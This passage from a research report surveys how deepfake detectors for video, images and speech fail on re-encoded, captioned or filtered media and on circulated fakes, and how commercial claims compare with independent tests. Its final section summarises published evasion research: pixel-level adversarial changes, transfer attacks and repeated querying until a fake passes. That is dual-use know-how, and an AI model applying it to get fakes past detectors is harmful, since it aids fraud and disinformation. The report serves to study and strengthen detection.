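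WaveRep's 14.1% detection rate therefore depends on how often the researchers re-encoded the videos. If it caught only about 1% of the fakes re-encoded five or more times, it must have caught about a third of those re-encoded once. If 90% of the videos had been re-encoded only once, instead of 40%, the overall rate would have been about 31%. Nobody knows the true mix among videos in circulation. A clip that has moved between several apps may well have been re-encoded five times, but the first platform to receive it can check it before re-encoding it. A detector like WaveRep is much more useful at that point than after the clip has been shared repeatedly.

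### Captions, logos and filters

Re-encoding is only one of the things that happen to a shared video. Liang and colleagues took 150 genuine clips and the matching fakes from all nine generators and applied common changes to both, so a detector could not succeed by spotting the changes. They tracked five setups of Skyra and a similar detector, BusterX++. The average detection rates were:

| Processing | Detection rate |
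|---|---|
| None beyond the benchmark's standard encoding | 46.0% |
| Conversion from one codec to another | 29.9% |
| Codec conversion and a news-style logo | 14.0% |
| Codec conversion and half the resolution | 7.9% |
| All of these, at 8 frames a second | 1.4% |

The logo is the most worrying item because it doesn't change the scene and anyone can paste one onto a fake. It also raised the share of genuine clips that passed from 79.1% to 88.5%, so the detectors seem to have associated news logos with authenticity. Some of the study's seven conventional detectors improved after the processing and others got worse, but on average they were close to guessing both before it (an AUC of 0.51) and after it (0.47).

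Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, studied the same problem using social-media clips. Their collection, DeepFake-MIX, combines clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms with fakes from 26 generation methods. Without retraining, all eight detectors they tested did worse on the social-media clips than on their usual benchmarks. LAA-Net, a face-swap detector, dropped the most, from 99% to 69% accuracy.

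That drop doesn't identify a cause, since the social-media clips had new generators, new subjects, re-encoding and on-screen clutter all at once. The researchers' separate tests of on-screen clutter are more informative. They added it to videos from standard collections and ran XceptionNet, a common image-recognition network that they had trained to detect fakes:

| Added to the video | Trained on FaceForensics++ | Trained on DeeperForensics |
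|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.3% | 99.4% |
| Watermark or logo | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Subtitles | 62.4% | 73.4% |
| Scrolling viewer comments | 48.7% | 81.2% |
| Stickers and emojis | 57.7% | 67.3% |

A harmless watermark cut the 99.4% score by a third. With another network, beauty filters increased both kinds of error. Heavy skin smoothing raised the share of missed fakes from 27.1% to 39.3%, and heavy face brightening raised the false-positive rate from 21.7% to 35.0%. The increase in false positives may matter more for a platform, because beauty filters are so common that it would be accusing ordinary users of posting deepfakes.

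Retraining recovered some of the loss. Adding random clutter to the training videos improved accuracy on social-media clips by about 5%, and detectors trained on DeepFake-MIX did about 10% better on other material. Those gains are much smaller than LAA-Net's 30-point fall. They also involve visible clutter, which hides part of the picture, so they provide little evidence about whether a detector could learn to handle five rounds of compression.

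### Unfamiliar subjects and cameras

Genuine videos can vary as much as fakes do. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on genuine footage with four common camera flaws: autofocus that hunts back and forth, skewed fast-moving objects, colored fringes at sharp edges, and grain in low light. At its default threshold, D3 had a false-positive rate 39 percentage points higher on these videos than on ordinary genuine ones. The rates of two other detectors rose by about 20 points. All three use motion between frames or fine camera traces, which the flaws disturb.

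Detectors built on language models had the opposite problem and missed more fakes when the subject was war, crime, an accident, a disaster or surveillance footage. These are the subjects on which a convincing fake could do the most damage. Skyra-RL's detection rate was 12.6 points lower on such fakes than on others, and Ivy-xDetector's was 13.7 points lower, a drop of about a third. Liu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this happens because these detectors partly judge whether a scene looks plausible, and real footage of disasters is also blurred, chaotic and strange.

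RA-Bench consists entirely of such material. The seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on public benchmarks, but on RA-Bench their average AUC ranged from 0.44 on the hardest generator to 0.57 on the easiest. For 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The public figures come from different videos, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the generators.

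Another experiment by Liang and colleagues isolates one factor, the amount of genuine material given to the generator. They had Wan 2.2 make three clips of each of the 1,830 genuine scenes, one from a text description only, one from the text and the first genuine frame, and one from the text and both the first and last frames. On average, the five setups of Skyra and BusterX++ caught 70.5% of the text-only clips, 42.7% of those made with the first frame, and 28.3% of those made with both frames. Somebody who animates a real photograph of a flood therefore has a much better chance of getting past these detectors than somebody who generates the flood from a text description.

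The conventional detectors didn't follow this pattern. Their average AUC was 0.33 for clips made from text alone, 0.51 with the first frame and 0.45 with both frames. The first figure may be so low because clips made from text look clean, like the genuine videos in many training sets, while real crisis footage is rough. Regenerating the fakes from four of the generators with different random starting points moved the average AUC by at most about 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the results.

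Large general-purpose models did somewhat better, but not well. The best of the ten that Liang and colleagues tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of about 63% when asked only whether a clip was real. Its accuracy ranged from 74.5% on clips from the generator LTX to 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

As in the Facebook contest, a detector can keep much of its ability to rank files and still give useless verdicts. GPT-5.5 called almost every clip in RA-Bench real, flagging only 3% to 4% of the fakes and less than 1% of the genuine clips. When Liang and colleagues asked for a numerical rating instead, the ratings separated fake from genuine clips somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.62, nearly as high as Gemini's 0.64.

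Liu and colleagues ran each detector at the threshold its developers had chosen. The results covered almost every possible behavior:

| Detector | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| MM-Det | 95.6% | 97.5% | 0.50 |
| D3 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 0.69 |
| WaveRep | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0.64 |
| RINE | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.49 |

WaveRep's default threshold is sensible for screening. It misses most fakes, but its likelihood ratio of about 24 is the highest in the table. FIRE flags everything, so its verdicts carry no information.

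A badly set threshold is the easiest failure to repair, because choosing a new one takes suitable files of known origin but no retraining. Ren and colleagues found several combinations of image detector and collection with an AUC above 0.8 and an accuracy below 50%, and a new threshold should improve accuracy in many of these cases. It won't help FIRE or MM-Det, whose scores barely separate real videos from fake ones. D3 would also remain unsuitable for screening, since it catches only 1.3% of fakes when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

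### What high benchmark scores measure

If detectors can score well by learning one generator's marks or a shortcut, a high score on a public benchmark may be weak evidence of forensic skill. Pagon and colleagues tested this by asking how much of a benchmark someone could solve without building a detector.

Researchers took large models that had been trained on huge quantities of video, images or speech without labels showing which files were fake. They froze each model's settings and trained only a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each of the model's output numbers by a weight and adds up the results. On AIGVDBench the best probe had an AUC of 0.885, behind the two best specialized detectors (0.898 and 0.894) but ahead of all the others. On the face-swap collection Celeb-DF++ the best probe had an AUC of 0.797, behind the best detector's 0.830 but ahead of seven others, which scored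 between 0.675 and 0.723.

For speech, the probe had an equal error rate of 4.8% on a well-known 2019 benchmark, compared with 4.0% for the best single system in the original competition. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags genuine files. A probe trained on that benchmark also caught an average of 88.8% of the fakes from 84 English speech generators, but only 39% of those from DeepGram, the lowest rate for any generator. The collection of fakes from these generators included no genuine recordings, so the test could not measure the probe's false alarm rate.

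Pagon and colleagues conclude that performance on these benchmarks depends more on a general understanding of video, images or speech than on forensic understanding. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a specialized detector has to beat a probe by a clear margin before its performance can be credited to its design. The frozen general-purpose models may have learned to recognize real traces of generation, which would make a probe's success good news for detection. They could also be passing on shortcuts such as video quality, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

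The comparison also favors the probes, because the researchers trained one on every layer of each model and reported the layer that did best on the test files. A real user couldn't choose the layer that way, and the choice matters a great deal. On Celeb-DF++, the AUC fell from 0.797 at layer 6 to 0.483 at layer 11.

### GenD, a detector that transfers

The best evidence that detectors do not always fail on new material comes from GenD, which Yermakov and colleagues built. It starts from a general-purpose image model with about 304 million parameters (the numbers set in training). Further training changes only 0.03% of them, roughly 90,000, in the layers that rescale signals as they pass through the network, plus a small classifier at the end.

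GenD treats each face as a point on a sphere by scaling the model's output z to length 1. Training then minimizes

L = L_classify + αL_align + βL_uniform

The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second is the average squared distance between two faces of the same class, so minimizing it pulls genuine faces closer to each other and fakes closer to each other. The third is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖x − y‖²) over pairs of faces x and y. It is large when faces are close together, so minimizing it spreads them over the sphere. For one of the three image models tested, α was 0.1 and β was 0.5. To judge a video, GenD scores 32 frames separately and averages the results.

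Yermakov and colleagues trained GenD on FaceForensics++ alone and tested it on 14 other face-forgery collections released between 2019 and 2025. Its average AUC was between 0.912 and 0.916, depending on the image model, compared with 0.884 and 0.885 for the two best recent detectors with public code. All 14 collections were new to the detector as the standard experiment defines it.

Limiting what training could change seems to have been essential. With the image model frozen and only a linear classifier trained, the average AUC was between 0.71 and 0.76. Training the rescaling layers too raised it to between 0.90 and 0.91, and the two extra terms in the formula added about half a point more on average. Adjusting all the parameters made the detector memorize its training set and do worse on other data. These results weaken the case for the strongest reading of the probe experiment, since frozen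 features fell far short of GenD on most of these collections.

At least for faces, a detector needs varied training data more than it needs the latest fakes. A detector trained on DeepSpeak v2, a 2025 collection, did well on that collection's own test files but poorly on several older collections, while one trained on the varied fakes of FaceForensics++ did well on collections from many different years.

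The 14 tests were not entirely blind, because the researchers chose the settings and when to stop training using videos from the training or validation portions of four collections that also supplied test videos. The test videos were separate, but the settings could still suit those collections better than an unfamiliar one. GenD was also much weaker on DeepSpeak v2, where its AUC was between 0.78 and 0.79, and the average does not measure performance at a 1% false-positive rate.

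GenD's result on Reality Perception Gap was far worse. Its AUC was 0.57, and at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 1.6% of the fakes. Re-encoding lowered its AUC by about 0.08, so most of the shortfall was there before re-encoding. The benchmark is not a fair test of GenD's main claim, because GenD analyzes only faces, and most of the footage shows disasters, streets and other scenes in which a face may be tiny or missing. GenD did better on fakes that replaced a person in a genuine video than on most other kinds. Nobody appears to have tested it on re-encoded face swaps from 2026, which would show whether it still transfers to new material.

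GenD's developers had not tested it against deliberate evasion, and the benchmarks of Liu and Liang do not include fakes adjusted until a particular detector passes them. Both benchmarks also remove the sound, which leaves out mismatches between speech and lip movement. In every experiment here, the researchers chose how many clips were re-encoded, relit or covered in captions. The experiments can therefore show that each change is enough to break a detector, but not what share of real failures it causes. That share depends on what people post, which collections of circulating fakes such as Deepfake-Eval-2024 try to sample.

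## Tests of detectors on media that circulated in public

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 2,036 videos, 1,820 audio files and 1,975 images, drawn from 88 websites and covering 52 languages. The files were collected through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that ran a free service for checking suspicious media. Journalists and fact-checkers used the service from April 2024, and the general public from September. They uploaded files, pasted links or tagged TrueMedia's bot on X, and staff added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Most of the researchers worked at TrueMedia, and Camp.org funded them.

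University groups have built smaller collections around public figures. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes maintained at Purdue University. The Purdue team checks social platforms every week, through separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts, and adds cases from news reports and fact-checkers. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), from Wuhan University, collected 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili.

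### Which fakes get into a sample

These collections miss fakes that nobody doubts and most fakes that people send privately, such as cloned-voice calls to a bank. Users also have little reason to submit a file that is obviously fake. The collections therefore over-represent files that were suspicious enough for somebody to check but convincing enough to need checking.

The genuine files are unusual too. A real photograph that someone wrongly called fake probably looks odder than an ordinary one, so false-positive rates on these collections may overstate the rate on ordinary uploads. Those rates are a better guide for fact-checkers, who mostly receive disputed files. The share of fakes in a collection (61% of the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024) also cannot be used to estimate the base rate on a platform.

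Labeling narrows the sample further. Chandra and colleagues' seven labelers looked for the original source or a professional fact-check, and otherwise judged the file by eye. They labeled an image fake if it showed at least three typical flaws of AI images, such as waxy skin or merged fingers, and excluded files they could not classify. A flawless fake image with no known source would therefore have been excluded. A very good lip-sync fake could do more damage to the test. The labelers took lip movements that matched the sound perfectly as a sign of a genuine recording, so they could have labeled the fake genuine, and a detector that caught it would have been marked wrong.

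The team lead rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels. Most disagreements were over whether a file was too uncertain to label. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy on the collection. But the recheck measures consistency, so it would not reveal a fake that fooled both people.

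For speech, Li and colleagues accepted a clip as fake if the post disclosed that AI had made it, or if the words clearly conflicted with the speaker's identity or known views. They left out doubtful cases. This keeps the labels fairly accurate, but it excludes an undisclosed clone of a politician making a believable remark, which is the kind of fake a careful forger would make.

Lin and colleagues first had ten hired labelers judge every political file without looking anything up. Specialists then used fact-checking sites and their own knowledge of events to check each file that fewer than eight labelers had called fake or that any labeler had called genuine. Memes, cartoons and Photoshop edits counted as fakes. Many of the detectors look only for AI generation, so some of the fakes they missed were files they were not designed to catch.

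### Open detectors

Chandra and colleagues ran three freely available detectors for each medium, without retraining them, and compared the results with the test data from the detectors' original papers:

| Medium | Average AUC on original test data | Average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
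| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Deepfake-Eval-2024 reports that detectors' AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with earlier benchmarks. The audio and image figures match the individual detectors' scores, but the video scores give a loss of about 41%. Even 41% understates the decline, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the average video detector lost nearly nine-tenths of its margin over guessing. One audio detector flagged every genuine clip as fake, and one image detector flagged 99% of the genuine images.

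Li and colleagues got similar results with newer speech detectors. One of them, XLSR+AASIST, had an equal error rate of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019, a standard laboratory benchmark. Its error rate was 7% on an earlier collection of English clips from YouTube and 49% on the 14-language collection. The best of the 11 detectors tested on that collection had an AUC of 0.67.

Results varied widely by language. One detector had an equal error rate of 1% in Hebrew and 80% in French, so it usually ranked genuine French speech as more suspicious than fakes. Several languages have few clips, so these figures are rough. Fakes also make up 86% of the clips from Douyin but only 8% of those from YouTube. A detector that reacted to YouTube's compression would therefore score badly for reasons that have little to do with voice cloning.

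Lin and colleagues tested 12 academic detectors, all trained on faces, and three detectors from DARPA's SemaFor program. The highest AUC among the academic detectors was 0.75 on political images and 0.74 on political videos. The SemaFor detectors had AUCs between 0.30 and 0.57 on images, and Kitware's labeled 99% of the fakes as real. The SemaFor detectors were built for images from older generators, mainly GANs, so this is a poor test of SemaFor as a whole, but it does show the results someone would have got by downloading these tools in 2025.

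The video scores in that study also depend on how the researchers combined the frame scores. They scored ten frames from each video and, if any scored above 0.5, averaged only those frames, so a wrong score on one frame was enough to classify a genuine video as fake.

Much of this agrees with laboratory experiments on why detectors fail. In Chandra and colleagues' test, two open video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Training them on part of the collection, which included such videos, reduced the gap to about 5%. Retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them, and captions also hurt detectors in the laboratory. Background music cut the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes. Forgers could easily exploit this weakness by adding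 music to a clip.

The effect of re-encoding is harder to see in these collections, because nearly every file had already been through a platform. When Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred or rotated the political files again, the AUC of most academic and government detectors changed by less than 10%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the first few re-encodings reduced detector performance and later ones had little further effect. A detector that seems robust on circulated files may therefore be one whose performance had already dropped because of earlier re-encoding.

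Training on circulated files helped, but unevenly. Training on 60% of Deepfake-Eval-2024 raised the best audio detector's AUC on the rest from 0.58 to 0.92, and the best video detector's from 0.63 to 0.82. Image detectors barely improved, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the small number of training images. The training and test files came from the same service in the same months, so the gains would probably be smaller on next year's fakes. When Li and colleagues changed only a detector's training data, from ASVspoof 2019 to the larger and more varied SpoofCeleb, its equal error rate on their collection fell from 49% to 28%, which is still far too high for the detector to be usable.

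The media in Deepfake-Eval-2024 date from 2024 or earlier. They predate the video generators Wan 2.2 and Seedance 2.0 from the laboratory tests, as well as Veo 3.1, Wan 2.6 and Grok Imagine 1.0, which *DF26* (2026) cites. The collection also excludes images and videos without a realistic human face, such as fake scenes of floods or empty streets.

### Commercial detectors

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies that had partnered with TrueMedia: Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Fraunhofer and Sensity AI. The companies had not seen the test files. No model reached 90% accuracy. The false-positive rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the share of flags that were correct and the number of files of each kind.

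| Best commercial system | AUC | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.90 | 82% | 71% | about 1% | about 60 |
| Audio | 0.93 | 89% | 84% | about 7% | about 13 |
| Video | 0.79 | 78% | 77% | about 21% | about 4 |

(Another image system had a higher accuracy, 86%, but a lower AUC.)

The image result is much better than any open detector's. On the platform in the base-rate example, with 1,000 fakes among a million daily files, that system would flag 710 fakes and wrongly flag about 11,000 genuine images. About 6% of its flags would be right, compared with about 1% for the detectors in that example. The 11,000 figure is based on roughly nine wrongly flagged images, so the true number could easily be half or double that.

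The audio result is weaker evidence. When the labelers could not trace a recording, they marked it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. The commercial detectors were therefore tested partly against labels that depended on their own results, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge.

The video system would be nearly useless for screening at that operating point. A newer test gives an idea of the effect of a stricter threshold. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested an April 2026 detector from their own company, BitMind, which keeps retraining its models on new fakes. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the detector had an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the best commercial score from 2024, and caught 24% of the fakes at a 1% false-positive rate. That is in the same range as the 14% WaveRep caught in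 Liu and colleagues' laboratory test, even though BitMind's detector was more than a year newer than the fakes.

Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial detectors on political images. Four of them (Is It AI, Reality Defender, AI or Not and Hive) had an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the best academic detector. The other five ranged from 0.39 to 0.86, so a commercial tool is not necessarily better than an academic one.

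On political video the advantage almost disappeared. Hive's AUC was 0.78, AI or Not's was 0.59, and Incode's was 0.45. Incode's tool is meant for identity checks and rejects files without a large enough face. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest AUC in the study on both images (0.97) and video (0.85). Fact-checkers had already exposed many of these fakes, so GPT-5's training data may have included reports about some of them. Such reports would not help it detect a fake that nobody has reported yet.

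Accuracy is a poor guide in this study because most of the files are fake. The open model LLaVA-v1.5-13B labeled every image fake and was right 86% of the time, more often than five of the nine commercial tools. That score is inconsistent with the 214 fake and 18 genuine images that Lin and colleagues list, which would make an always-fake answer right 92% of the time. The published scores instead fit 200 fake and 32 genuine images. For video, they fit 141 fake and 32 genuine files, but the paper lists 146 and 27.

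*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial and open detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 genuine. The researchers picked the images by hand to be difficult. The fakes include near-copies of genuine selfies with only the face swapped, stills from video generators, and real photographs that a phone's AI editor had changed in one spot. Most of the images are no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The benchmark is a stress test, so its scores do not estimate accuracy on circulating media.

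| Detector | AUC | Detection rate | Genuine images flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 3 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 0 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 0 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 2 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 0 |
| DRCT (best open detector by AUC) | 0.87 | 35% | 2 |

The median AUC was 0.90 for the five commercial products, 0.63 for seven general-purpose models and 0.57 for 24 open detectors. Two open detectors from the laboratory experiments did badly, with AUCs of 0.60 for GenD and 0.39 for AIDE. Still, the open detector DRCT ranked the images better than the commercial product Sightengine did.

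TruthScan and Hive generally scored fakes higher than genuine images, but they missed about two-thirds of the fakes because their default thresholds were too high for this material. Ren and colleagues found the same mismatch in open detectors. There were no false positives among the 21 genuine images, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as 14% by the 3/n rule.

Commercial detectors may outperform open ones mostly because of their training data. After retraining, the best open detectors came within three percentage points of the best commercial systems on Deepfake-Eval-2024, with 86% accuracy against 89% for audio and 75% against 78% for video. Commercial companies can afford to keep collecting new fakes, while most open detectors are not updated after release.

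### Advertised and measured accuracy

Very few published results allow a direct comparison between a company's advertised accuracy and an outsider's measurement of the same product. Contracts with the companies barred Chandra and colleagues from attaching names to scores. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim accuracy above 98% or 99%, but they don't identify those companies. Four of the tools they tested (Winston, BrandWell, Illuminarty and Deepfake Detector) scored below 65% on images, but these may not be the tools the claims describe. The claims may also cover only AI-generated images, whereas the test set includes memes and Photoshop edits.

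The closest match concerns Reality Defender's speech detection. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for a competitor, cite a published equal error rate of 5.5% for a Reality Defender system in the ASVspoof 5 contest in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. The commercial product's results were very different on the leaderboard in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which scores detectors on 4,524 short English clips and keeps the answers private. The product missed only 3.6% of the fakes but flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips, and it declined to judge 17% of the files. The contest system may not be the one the company sells, and a higher threshold might fix much of the problem, but customers get the product with its default threshold.

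Podonos tested detectors on newly generated fakes instead of ones that had circulated, and there are other reasons to treat its results with care. It ran only three commercial systems itself, one each from Resemble AI (98% accurate), Hive (84%) and Reality Defender (71%). The other commercial vendors ran their own detectors and submitted the answers, and all of them scored at least 87%. Since October 2026, the rules have let vendors see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, so weak results can be left out of the table. The genuine clips come from three public speech collections, which developers could have used for training.

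All of these cautions apply to Neural Defend's 99.93% accuracy on that leaderboard (three errors in 4,524 clips), and the company's own staff wrote the report. Of the company's products, Deshmukh and colleagues independently tested only the one for images. It was the best of the 36 systems they tested, but it wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images.

BitMind's own figures show how much a detector's score depends on the images used to test it. Its image detector had an AUC of 0.998 on one public set of Twitter images and 0.915 on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. Both sets contain media from social platforms, so a company could truthfully advertise either number as a result on real-world images. Miyachi and Uys also acknowledge an independent audit that found public detection tools, including BitMind's, missed many fakes.

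Outside tests of Hive and Reality Defender vary just as much. The false-positive rates for political media in this table follow from Lin and colleagues' published accuracy and miss rates:

| Company and material | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Genuine files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive, political images | 82% | 3% | 32 |
| Hive, VendorBench-100 images | 30% | 0% | 21 |
| Hive, political video | 34% | 9% | 32 |
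| Hive, Podonos speech | 70% | 2% | 2,262 |
| Reality Defender, political images | 94% | 13% | 32 |
| Reality Defender, VendorBench-100 images | 84% | 10% | 21 |
| Reality Defender, Podonos speech | 96% | 54% | about 1,900 |

Lin and colleagues' discussion describes Hive's video tool as too quick to call real videos fake, but in their test it did the opposite, passing two-thirds of the fakes and wrongly flagging about three genuine videos. The two image tests of Hive were ten months apart, so the company may have changed its model or threshold between them. The difference in results could also come entirely from the images, since one set contains political pictures that fact-checkers had mostly dealt with already and the other is a small, hand-picked set of hard cases. A buyer who saw only the 82% would have expected the tool to miss about one fake in five, but it missed more than two in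 three on the harder set.

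## Experiments on deliberate evasion

Evasion means deliberately altering a fake so that a detector classifies it as genuine. Sharing also alters files, but it affects genuine and fake files alike, and nobody chooses those changes to fool a detector. A forger alters only the fakes and can keep trying until the detector classifies one as genuine.

Photographing a screen or scanning a print, which researchers call re-digitization, is common and often honest, but a forger can also do it to evade detection. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* reports that the image detector DIRE was 79.4% accurate on a whole test collection but 1.4% accurate on its re-digitized images, though the second figure is probably a detection rate. DRCT, the best open detector by AUC in the VendorBench-100 test, fell less, from 89.6% to 64.3%.

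Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, measured the effects of both compression and deliberate evasion in a benchmark called ImageDetectBench. Each of its four test sets has 1,000 genuine images and 1,000 AI images generated from the captions of genuine ones. On one set, the academic detector DE-FAKE was 94% accurate, and 88% accurate after fairly heavy JPEG compression. When the researchers instead computed changes to defeat it, DE-FAKE missed every fake, although no pixel changed by more than 0.3% of the brightness range.

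### Hiding traces by hand

Researchers call the study of evasion counter-forensics or anti-forensics. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018) cites two papers from 2007, *Tamper hiding*, by Kirchner and Böhme, and *Can we trust digital image forensics?*, by Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues. The second paper targets two of the methods described at the start of this report, detecting traces of resizing and matching a photograph to a camera by its sensor noise. It shows how to resize images without leaving the telltale pattern and how to make a photograph appear to come from a camera that did not take it.

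Forensic researchers developed tests to detect these disguises. In 2010 Goljan, Fridrich and Chen published one for copied sensor noise. A forger who copies a camera's noise pattern from photographs posted online also copies a little of the other noise in them, so an examiner who has the same photographs can find that noise in the forgery. For resizing, *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) lists detectors, then methods for hiding the resizing, then detectors that recognize the hiding.

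In all of this work, the forger had to understand a particular test and design a way to evade it. A forger doesn't need that understanding to attack a trained detector, because a computer can search for changes that lower the network's score even if nobody knows which features the network uses.

### Carlini and Farid's attacks

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, tested how much this matters. Their main target was a detector trained on fakes from one generator, ProGAN, which also recognized fakes from ten others. It coped well with ordinary processing, keeping an AUC above 0.94 after compression and blurring. The researchers then altered fakes on purpose, either with full access to the detector's code and parameters ("white-box") or with none ("black-box"):

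| Access to the detector | What changed in the fakes | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some pixels, by one brightness step of 255 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Full | 40% of pixels, by one step | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Full | Up to all pixels, by one step | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Full | One visible patch covering 1% of the image | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| Full | The generator's own settings | 0.99 | 0.17 |

An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, but the defender can't fix it by reversing the verdicts, because the detector still gives unaltered fakes high scores.

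For the attack without access to the target detector, Carlini and Farid trained a simpler detector and altered fakes until it failed to catch them. The altered fakes also fooled the target, although the simpler detector had a different design and an AUC of only 0.85. With full access to a second published detector, the researchers cut the share of ProGAN fakes it caught from 99% to zero.

They could also make genuine photographs look fake, which matters to anyone whose evidence an opponent wants to discredit. To fool the detector on half of the genuine images, they had to alter just under 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% for half of the fakes.

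### Why small changes flip a classifier

The main reason is the number of inputs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the detector as 150,528 numbers. Suppose the detector simply multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every number shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the shifts add up and the score falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). Random noise of the same size raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, so most of it cancels. With equal weights, the coordinated change moves the score about √n times as much as typical noise, or nearly 390 times as much for this image. A real network behaves roughly like a weighted sum over very small changes.

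*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of random noise and of changes crafted to evade detection, with the same maximum size, on seven detectors. The noise lowered their AUC by 10% to 16% on average, depending on its strength, while the crafted changes lowered it by 65% to 87%. A detector that tolerates noise, compression and blur may therefore have no resistance to a forger's crafted changes.

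Forensic detectors seem especially fragile. The detector Carlini and Farid attacked failed after changes 16 times smaller than those needed to fool the same kind of network trained to recognize objects. This makes sense, since an object takes up much of the picture and the traces of a generator are faint. The average change that fooled the detector also lined up with JPEG's 8-by-8 pixel blocks. They suspected but did not confirm that the network had learned to rely on compression artifacts in its training images.

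### Attackers with no access

Keeping a detector secret protects it only if changes made against other detectors don't carry over. In Eddoubi and colleagues' experiments, changes made against a single detector carried over mostly to detectors of similar design. Those made against detectors built on CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, left two conventional networks with AUCs of 0.93 or more. Changes made against six varied detectors at once were much more effective. At medium strength, they reduced the AUC to between 0.02 and 0.36 for whichever detector the researchers had left out.

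The researchers then altered images against all seven detectors and released the results as a public test set, which they ran on detectors that other groups had trained independently:

| Detector | AUC, unaltered images | AUC, weak changes | AUC, medium changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
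| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The detector with the best score on unaltered images did much worse than AIDE on altered ones, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to resistance. These figures probably overstate what a forger would gain. Eddoubi and colleagues altered the genuine images as well, which lowers the AUC further, and they don't describe the medium changes as imperceptible. They also saved the images without lossy compression. JPEG compression roughly halved the effect on some CLIP-based detectors but did much less to protect the conventional networks. A forger could presumably prepare changes that survive it.

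A smaller version of the test covered two commercial products, using 50 fakes and 50 genuine images. Sightengine caught 66% of the unaltered fakes and none of the altered ones. Hive's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%. Neither product flagged a genuine image, but each missed more than a third of the unaltered fakes. Strong random noise can also weaken commercial detectors. In Guo and colleagues' test on 100 fakes, it cut Hive's detection rate from 100% to 77% and Illuminarty's from 80% to 14%.

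Newer detectors can still be evaded. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 against an attack published before them. Several were no more accurate than guessing, though one held up better than the rest. Evasion also takes less skill than it used to. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that leading detectors widely failed on fakes that people without technical expertise could prepare with commercial AI services.

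Disguises that aren't aimed at any detector can also work, as they did in the SAFE speech contest and NIST's anti-forensics study.

### Attackers who can ask for verdicts

A forger who can submit files to a detector can use its answers to find one that passes. Carlini and Farid point out that somebody who wants any convincing portrait for a fake profile can keep uploading different ones. If the detector catches 90% of them, one should pass after ten attempts on average. Leibowicz and colleagues make the same calculation for a detector that is right 99.9% of the time, which a forger could beat with about 1,000 variations of one file.

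This arithmetic assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of passing. If the detector detects a stable mark that the generator leaves on everything, it could catch all 1,000 variations. But a forger who uses each of the detector's answers to choose the next attempt may need far fewer attempts.

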